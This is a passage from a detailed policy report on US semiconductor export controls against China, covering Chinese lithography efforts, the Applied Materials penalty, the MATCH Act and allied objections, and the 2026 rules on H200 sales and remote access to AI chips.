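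The gap in speed between individual chips is also growing. Nvidia's best AI chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, expects it to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2027 is almost the same, but both estimates rely on the two companies' published plans, so they don't confirm each other. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has since brought its next processor forward by nine months, to early 2027.

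### Replacing the foreign machines

Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, according to CSIS, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. Nearly all of the Chinese equipment was for making older chips. The share has probably risen since. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers.

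Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools to replace. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, as the manufacturer of China's first mass-produced immersion scanners. It reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and twenty in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025. The Chinese machines still need testing and may not be accurate enough for the repeated exposures SMIC uses. Even if they can handle only simpler layers, they could free SMIC's ASML scanners for the difficult ones.

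The EUV project is much further from production. Potkin reports in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype nearly fills a factory floor. TrendForce noted that it contains parts from older ASML systems and can generate EUV light, but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In July 2026 Reuters still described the project as years from production.

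ASML had its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use EUV commercially until 2018, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. China should be faster because it has hired people who built EUV machines. But their expertise cannot substitute for Zeiss's mirrors, and a project that uses second-hand parts cannot equip a whole fab.

Know-how is spreading more easily within China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest 7 nm processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on the government's orders. If Hua Hong can get the machines, it could avoid years of trials, and restrictions aimed at SMIC alone would matter less.

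Huawei also hopes to get around the lithography problem by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. The export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers. At Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Huawei doesn't plan to stack an AI processor until 2030, and yield is again the main difficulty. If 12% of very large dies work, only about 1% of randomly matched pairs will have two good dies. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid much of that waste.

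### Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC

SMIC also obtained restricted equipment from the United States. In the spring of 2020, Applied Materials expected some of its Chinese customers to face restrictions soon, and it planned to start building ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, at its plant in Massachusetts and finish them at its subsidiary in South Korea. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes how the plan developed.

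On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send implanter equipment to SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials shipped equipment for 54 implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences, and BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments. The equipment was worth about $126 million in total.

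At the time, the company was applying for licences to ship the same kind of equipment directly from Massachusetts. It apparently believed that finishing the machines in South Korea took them outside American law, but BIS decided they were still American goods.

BIS (2026) announced that Applied Materials had settled in February 2026 for $252 million, the legal maximum. The company also agreed to audits, and the managers responsible no longer work there. TrendForce reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action. The fine was about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue and came more than three years after the last shipment. A company that feared losing a major customer to foreign competitors might have accepted the risk of such a fine, so the managers' departure may be the stronger deterrent.

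The illegal shipments were small compared with what SMIC had bought lawfully. Between 2016 and 2020 the company paid Applied Materials $1.4 billion for 180 machines, many of which are still running. Prosecutors also pursued Cadence, a software supplier, which agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university.

### Whether the controls backfired

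Some critics say the controls created the Chinese competitors they were supposed to hold back. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Centre, told Sterling that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". A Chinese fab would normally reject a Chinese-made scanner that was slower and less accurate than ASML's. It may accept one if it fears that the United States will cut off ASML's machines or repairs, and the toolmaker can then use the fab's money and test results to improve.

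Allen replies that China had decided to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese toolmakers, including an immersion DUV scanner by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. China also came to dominate solar panels and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls. Research spending by China's largest listed toolmakers grew very quickly before 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterward.

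These facts show that China would have tried without the controls, but not that it would have tried as hard. Some of Allen's own evidence supports the critics. In 2019, when no major US controls applied to it, YMTC began a campaign involving more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain. It had seen the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, the year before. Allen accepts that the controls made China's government and companies want domestic equipment more. But he argues that wanting it isn't enough, because the later rules also took away the foreign parts and experts that Chinese toolmakers had been using.

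CNAS says that selling machines to China also helps Chinese toolmakers, because Chinese engineers learn from the equipment and the people who service it. That weakens the case for unrestricted sales, but it doesn't show whether a fab learns more from a foreign machine it can study or from a domestic one it has to help fix.

The immersion scanner arrived about a year and a half after the roadmap's deadline, which was set before the controls existed. If the controls sped up the work, they did not do so enough to meet that deadline. But governments often miss ambitious targets, and the scanner might have arrived even later without the controls.

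A fairer test would compare machines that the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted with similar machines that stayed unrestricted. Suppose Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from 5% to 20% for the restricted machines and from 15% to 25% for the unrestricted ones. The extra five-percentage-point gain in restricted machines would be some evidence that the controls sped up substitution. If the gains were equal, Allen's explanation would be more plausible. Researchers would also have to compare how well the machines work, because a fab with no alternative may buy a poor one.

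Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that fear future controls also replace unrestricted machines, as YMTC's campaign shows. The two groups could therefore grow at the same rate even if the controls caused much of the growth. Comparing the years before and after the ZTE case would help, but China was also increasing its subsidies then. The fabs could best explain their choices, but they have little reason to tell foreign researchers which machines they bought out of fear and which they would have bought anyway.

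## Truce, retaliation and the MATCH Act, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, US officials generally treated the chipmaking controls as a security matter and kept them out of trade talks. In autumn 2025, China answered a new American rule with export controls of its own, and the two governments agreed to suspend both. In 2026, members of Congress dissatisfied with the administration's approach to China tried to write the restrictions on chipmaking machines into law. Their bill would also impose those restrictions on allied companies if allied governments did not.

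### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List used to restrict only the companies it named. A listed chipmaker could set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy American parts through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too. On September 29, 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which treats a company as listed if listed companies own 50% or more of it.

BIS adds listed owners' stakes together. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip designer and another owns 25%, the designer counts as listed and exporters need a licence to supply it. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but not the size of its stake must determine the size or apply for a licence. A listed company could still avoid the rule by selling its stake down to 49%, so BIS told exporters to treat large minority stakes as a warning sign.

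The rule also covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and appliances, because it belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. On September 30 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, citing fears that the company's know-how and production would move to China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* attributes this partly to American pressure over the rule. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. Carmakers had no quick replacement for the missing chips, many of which cost only a few cents each.

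### China's rare-earth controls

On October 9, 2025, China announced controls on rare earths, a group of 17 metals. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position wafers, and toolmakers coat the inner walls of etching chambers with yttrium oxide to protect them from the plasma.

China's commerce ministry applied the controls to goods made abroad, much as BIS had done. A foreign-made magnet would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, whereas the usual American threshold for sales to China is 25%. A Japanese company, for example, would have needed permission from Beijing to sell ASML a $1,000 magnet containing $1 of Chinese dysprosium. The ministry also claimed authority over rare-earth products made abroad with Chinese technology, and it planned to refuse licences to companies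 at least half owned by companies on its control list.

The ministry said it would decide case by case on exports used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the machines and materials needed to produce them. TSMC, Samsung and ASML would have depended on suppliers that had to tell Chinese officials what their products were for. China could have learned from the suppliers' applications where the supply chain was weakest.

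The rules for foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1 but never did, so it is unclear how China would have enforced them. Officials would have struggled to trace a gram of dysprosium through a Japanese alloy maker and a German motor company, but China could have cut off any company it caught ignoring the rules.

### The truce

Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and their governments agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls until November 10, 2026. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points.

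Both governments kept their older rules. China still required licences for seven rare earths it had restricted in April 2025, including yttrium and dysprosium, though it promised to make the licences easier to get. The United States kept its restrictions on chipmaking machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule from November 9, 2026, to January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason for the two-month extension. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule will then come back into force, so exporters have to keep checking who owns their customers.

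The truce may have been a sensible trade, because American manufacturers had no quick substitute for Chinese rare earths. But it also gave allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a reason to hesitate before adopting unpopular controls at Washington's request, since Washington might later bargain away its own. The administration had not been adding controls either. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that BIS had not substantively updated its chipmaking rules since December 2024.

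### Foreign-owned fabs in China

The United States tightened its rules for allied companies with fabs in China. Samsung makes more than a third of its NAND memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes 16 nm and 28 nm chips in Nanjing. After one-year authorisations in 2022, BIS had given all three companies open-ended permission to bring in American equipment without a licence for each shipment.

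In August and September 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw these permissions on December 31. It planned to license what the fabs needed to keep running, but nothing that would expand them or upgrade their processes. BIS expected about a thousand extra licence applications a year. Shortly before the deadline, it compromised and gave the companies annual licences for 2026.

An annual licence lets a fab keep running, but a company deciding whether to spend billions on a production line needs to know it can get spare parts for a decade. BIS can also ask for concessions at each renewal, which gives Washington leverage over South Korean and Taiwanese companies as well as Chinese ones.

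### China's measures against Japan

China pressured Japan for a different reason. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. China demanded a retraction, and Takaichi refused.

On January 6, 2026, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan for military users or for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's armed forces. It also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed such goods on. In February it barred Chinese companies from supplying dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations, mostly in defence, shipbuilding and aerospace, and put 20 more on a watch list.

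This left Japanese toolmakers and their suppliers in doubt. Tokyo Electron doesn't make weapons, but its tools are used to make advanced chips, which BIS had argued in 2022 have military uses. A Japanese company that needs Chinese yttrium for chamber coatings may have to persuade Chinese officials that none of its customers supply the armed forces. Japan has been buying more rare earths elsewhere since China cut off supplies during a dispute in 2010, but it still gets well over half from China.

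China also opened an anti-dumping investigation on January 7 into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit films containing silicon. Such investigations normally take a year and can end in import duties. China did not target Japanese photoresist, probably because doing so would have hurt its own fabs most.

These measures make it riskier for Japan to tighten its chip controls, because China could respond by delaying licences for materials that Japanese toolmakers need.

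### What the MATCH Act would ban

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in the House and the Senate. It would stop sales of "chokepoint" machines to almost any buyer in China. It would also stop nearly all sales and servicing to advanced Chinese fabs and to certain named companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers machines that China does not make in high volume and to the standard of the world's leading supplier. The test applies as of the day the bill becomes law so, read literally, it would keep a machine under export control even if Chinese toolmakers matched it two years later.

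The MATCH Act would automatically cover some machines, including all immersion DUV scanners, regardless of their precision. The Dutch government can currently approve the sale of an older immersion scanner to a Chinese fab that makes car chips, but under the bill such a sale would face a policy of refusal. The bill also lists cryogenic etchers, which chill the wafer far below freezing so that the plasma can cut deep, narrow holes without widening them. Memory makers use these machines to etch through hundreds of layers.

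The stricter rules for particular fabs would apply to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and every toolmaker based in China. For these companies, even ordinary pumps and valves would need a licence that officials would refuse.

The ban on servicing covers repairs, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and "process adjustments". An ASML engineer in the Netherlands could not advise SMIC over the phone about a scanner it bought years ago. American toolmakers have faced similar limits since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs, according to ChinaTalk.

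Existing fabs in China that belong to foreign companies would be exempt, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Other foreign companies might still be restricted, because both bills extend the restrictions to any company with a "technology transfer or collaboration agreement" with a named Chinese company, and do not clearly limit this to fabs in China. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, agreed in 2024 to have Hua Hong make some of its microcontrollers, so a literal reading could cover its fabs in France and Italy, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

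### The 150-day deadline

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If the act became law on January 1, 2027, US officials would have until March 2 to list the covered machines and fabs, and the deadline for allies would be May 31. Officials could extend the allies' deadline once, to August 29, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

If an ally still had not complied, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to its machines. The act covers any foreign machine with controlled American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which in practice means every modern chipmaking machine. Since December 2024, BIS has exempted Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from a similar rule, and the MATCH Act would in effect end that exemption unless their governments tightened their own controls.

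The department could also restrict the parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's scanners, and BIS could forbid Cymer to supply them for machines going to China.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) follows the same plan with several changes.

| Provision | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 |
|---|---|---|
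| Companies named in the opening findings | 15, including ten equipment companies | 5 |
| When China counts as making enough of a machine | "High volume", not defined | Enough for 75% of demand from China and other countries of concern |
| When a Chinese machine counts as good enough | Comparable to the market leader's | Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it |
| Before applying US rules to an ally | Officials report that its controls do not match | Officials must also certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would seriously harm US security |
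| A new foreign-owned advanced fab in China | Loses nearly all supplies | Loses only the chokepoint machines |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The two versions differ more than ChinaTalk suggests in calling them identical in substance. An administration could find it easier to avoid a fight with the Netherlands under the Senate bill, because it could decline to certify that diplomacy had failed. The House bill would expire before most of today's scanners wear out. The findings matter less than they seem to, because both bills restrict all Chinese toolmakers, named or not.

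Neither bill sets a date for issuing the rules against an ally that misses the deadline, so a president who wanted to protect a truce with China could delay them.

### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in the spring. A replacement text for the committee's April 22 meeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) changed "covered" equipment to "key" equipment and let companies give officials information in confidence.

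In July, lawmakers moved to attach the act and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. The House passed its version of the defence bill that month, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

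The act's place in the final bill remained uncertain into December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the leaders needed. Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

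Negotiators released their text of the defense bill on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary of reports by the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg, lists the MATCH Act among the bill's contents. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers water projects and forest management, so a member who objected only to the chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill to oppose them. As of December 9, neither chamber had held its final vote.

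### The case for the act

The sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries and front companies, and from buying equipment from allied toolmakers that American ones may not sell. A countrywide ban deals with the first problem because it applies whichever Chinese company places the order. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts says the present rules put "American companies last". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

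American toolmakers have a strong argument about fairness, because Japanese and Dutch competitors can still sell and repair machines at fabs that American companies cannot supply. According to ChinaTalk, servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income. But American companies would also lose business under the MATCH Act. It would require officials to extend the countrywide ban to cryogenic etchers, which Lam Research sells, within 150 days, whatever the allies did.

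The act would also prevent the administration from offering China access to these machines in negotiations. ChinaTalk compares it to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, in which Congress required continued arms sales to Taiwan after President Carter withdrew diplomatic recognition. If China demanded scanners in exchange for rare earths, American negotiators could reply that only Congress could agree to that. China might retaliate anyway, since its rare-earth controls would hurt American companies just as much whether Congress or the president had imposed the restrictions.

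### The allies' objections

The Dutch government says it should decide what Dutch companies export. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given the existing rules, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The Dutch can fairly point out that they have already restricted exports of ASML's best scanners, and that the act would punish them for not adopting stricter limits that Congress set on its own.

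ASML would lose sales of machines that its own government considers safe to license. The research firm Morningstar estimated that €5–7 billion in sales were at risk, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the figure at up to $9 billion. The higher figure is close to everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026. Morningstar thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. That would limit the immediate loss, but ASML might need its Chinese customers when the AI boom slows.

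EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on November 30. Šefčovič offered closer coordination with the United States and said European controls had "no leakage". That may be true of the machines Europe restricts, but the bill's sponsors mainly object to sales and repairs that European law allows.

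Japan has at least as much to lose. Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and Screen all sell to Chinese fabs, and China is already restricting exports to Japan. The Japanese government would have to choose between new Chinese retaliation and American control over its toolmakers. It also relies on the United States for its defence. It could reasonably ask for guaranteed supplies of rare earths before risking Chinese retaliation.

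### China's response

China argues that the United States uses domestic law to control trade between other countries. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) points out that many of the key technologies are Dutch or Japanese, so Washington needs its allies to make the ban work. China can also say that a ban on every immersion scanner would hurt factories that make chips for cars and washing machines, which is hard to justify as a military precaution. China's complaint about U.S. jurisdiction abroad is less convincing after October 2025, when China claimed authority over Japanese magnets containing a trace of Chinese metal.

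On April 7, 2026, China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws whose reach it considers unlawful. CSIS expects China to use these powers, and new rules on supply-chain security, if the MATCH Act passes. A company that obeyed the American ban could then face penalties in China, where ASML and Tokyo Electron have staff and offices.

CSIS also warns that the act could worsen the shortage of memory chips caused by the AI boom. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, so a sudden end to servicing would reduce the world's supply and raise prices for phones and servers. This is the act's most immediate cost, and it would fall largely on buyers outside China. CSIS recommends selling China more critical technology, because dependence gives the United States leverage. But China is already trying to end that dependence by telling its fabs to buy at least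 half the equipment for new lines from domestic suppliers.

### Whether pressure on allies would work

Even without Dutch help, the United States could probably stop ASML from selling new immersion scanners to China. ASML needs American light sources and would lose far more without them than without its Chinese customers, and scanners are hard to hide.

Servicing would be harder to stop. Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's advanced machines would stop working within a year without it, but the newsletter doubts this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers in China, often through subcontractors, and Chinese fabs could employ them directly. Parts are a bigger problem for the fabs, because the lasers in DUV scanners wear out and the main suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply some replacements.

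YMTC's experience supports those doubts. Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers in October 2022, yet YMTC kept its fabs running and later brought out denser memory. It still had help from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so losing American, Dutch and Japanese support at once would do more damage. Output and yields would most likely fall gradually as parts ran out, with the worst effects in lithography.

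Allied governments would matter most in this slower contest. Spare parts are much easier to smuggle than a scanner, and Dutch and Japanese customs officers are better placed than American ones to find them. But those officers might not search thoroughly to enforce a law their governments opposed.

Europe resisted similar pressure in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act would cause less anger because it follows years of negotiation and threatens company profits, whereas the Europeans saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply. But a 1996 EU law can forbid European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. If the EU added the MATCH Act to that law, ASML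 would have to break either American or European rules.

More recent experience supports the sponsors, since the Dutch government tightened its rules in 2024 to regain control over two ASML scanners. However, that change was narrow and left most business with China intact. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would ask allied governments to give up nearly all sales to China's leading chipmakers in less than six months.

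CSIS doubts that the US government could negotiate such an agreement in time, because BIS has lost many experienced staff and cut back contact with foreign governments. Japan and the Netherlands both adopted controls beyond the Wassenaar lists in 2023, although CSIS claims they cannot. They would need a reason to do so again. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also argue that the United States must get its partners to cooperate. Both bills require officials to assess incentives for the allies, but neither funds them.

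## From control of chipmaking to control of computing power, 2023 to 2026

Controls on finished chips affect AI sooner than controls on chipmaking machines, because a fab that cannot buy new scanners can keep using its old ones. Since 2022 the United States has decided which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and in November 2026 it began to limit how many they may rent in other countries. It also gave TSMC and other foundries more responsibility for stopping Chinese orders.

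### Why computing power

Compute governance means controlling or monitoring access to computing power to influence who can build or run advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, was the first full account of the idea. Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and officials can't easily tell who has them.

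Compute is easier to regulate than algorithms because it is physical. A large cluster of AI chips can draw as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide. A supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and add up their speed. Almost every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC and ASML, and most are Nvidia designs, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few companies.

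Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use this position to see who was training large models, direct compute towards beneficial projects and enforce safety rules. They also warned that this approach would work badly for small, specialised models, some of which could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

The United States briefly tried the first of these uses. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, the government has used its control of compute mainly to hold back China, a goal that requires much less agreement on what safe AI development looks like.

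### From performance limits to H200 sales

The first limits on AI chips, set in October 2022, covered only those that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and relied instead on a measure called total processing performance (TPP).

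A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest result. The 2023 rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some slower ones with high performance per unit of area.

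In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend these limits to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, let 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and gave most other countries a national quota. The standard quota was 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which are as fast as the H200 but have less memory. The rule also restricted the export of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

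Chip companies and many of the countries with quotas objected. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there to obtain advanced chips without licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The administration also relaxed the limits for China. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s there if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced almost automatic refusal with case-by-case review. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, this review covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000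 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, and the buyer must check who uses the chips remotely.

Supporters of the sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software, and the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. But an H200 has more than three times the performance at which a chip required a licence in 2023. 100,000 H200s provide as much computing power as about 170,000 of Huawei's 2026 processors, based on Epoch AI's figures for those processors.

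### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent better chips than they were allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and said so again in 2014. A Chinese company still needed a licence to own restricted chips at a foreign subsidiary, as BIS confirmed in guidance that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described in June. But it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

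US officials suspected that some exports to Southeast Asia were being sent on to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, was one of the companies under scrutiny. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Johnson describes the control as covering data centres in those countries, but the text of *Addressing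 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) covers them "wherever located". BIS will review applications case by case.

Under the rule, BIS still regulates the chips, which remain subject to American rules after they are sold. A change in how a data centre uses them can count as a new transfer. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) wrongly describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export.

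Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 of Nvidia's B200s, each with a TPP of 36,000, to serve a South Korean bank. A year later it wants to rent 500 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 500 would provide 18 million TPP, so the Malaysian company needs a US licence even though the chips stay where they are. It could rent out 300 without a licence, because they provide only 10.8 million. If it rents another 300 to the Chinese company from a site in Thailand, and the two sites share their work over a network, BIS counts all 600 chips together.

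Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future purchases. That threat should be effective, because a data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips will soon struggle to compete. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so operators may worry about past contracts as well.

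The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so a Chinese video app company does not have to move its foreign operations. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos or train a chatbot, and a company that rents out the chips may not be able to tell which they are doing without violating its customers' privacy.

### How many chips reach the limit

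The faster the chip, the fewer a Chinese customer can rent. These figures use the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300, in GB300 systems | 60,000 | 201 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so two racks are below the limit and three are above it. The B300's high TPP comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which help more in running models than in training them. At 16 bits, it is hardly faster than the B200. A developer who wants to train a model without a licence would therefore get better training performance from 333 B200s than from 200 B300s.

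A cluster at the limit can theoretically perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Training rarely achieves more than about 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, which leaves 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 10^25 a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit rules out the largest runs.

The limit leaves room for smaller training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. About 760 chips of that speed could repeat the work in five months. A company could also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model across them would be hard, but the company could easily use them to serve customers or run separate experiments.

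### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

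John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country could help with American checks and would not allow evasion. China threatened to retaliate.

BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Governments in Southeast Asia therefore have to help enforce American policy or risk losing the data centres they have spent years trying to attract.

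### TSMC as a checkpoint

The same rule made it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad. Until then, a foundry or an approved packaging company could clear an order under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The November rule removes both transistor-count routes for designers that are based, or whose parent companies are based, in China, other countries of concern or the five added countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that Chinese companies could use a front company in Southeast Asia and divide a design into parts, each below the limit. For example, they could split an AI processor with 80 billion transistors into three dies of about 27 billion each, which another company would join later.

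Before November 19, a Singaporean company could order a 12 nm television chip with eight billion transistors, and TSMC could package it in Taiwan, confirm the transistor count and deliver it without a licence. Now TSMC has to find out where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. If the United States has not approved or authorised the designer, TSMC has to treat the chip as an AI chip and wait for a licence before sending it to Singapore.

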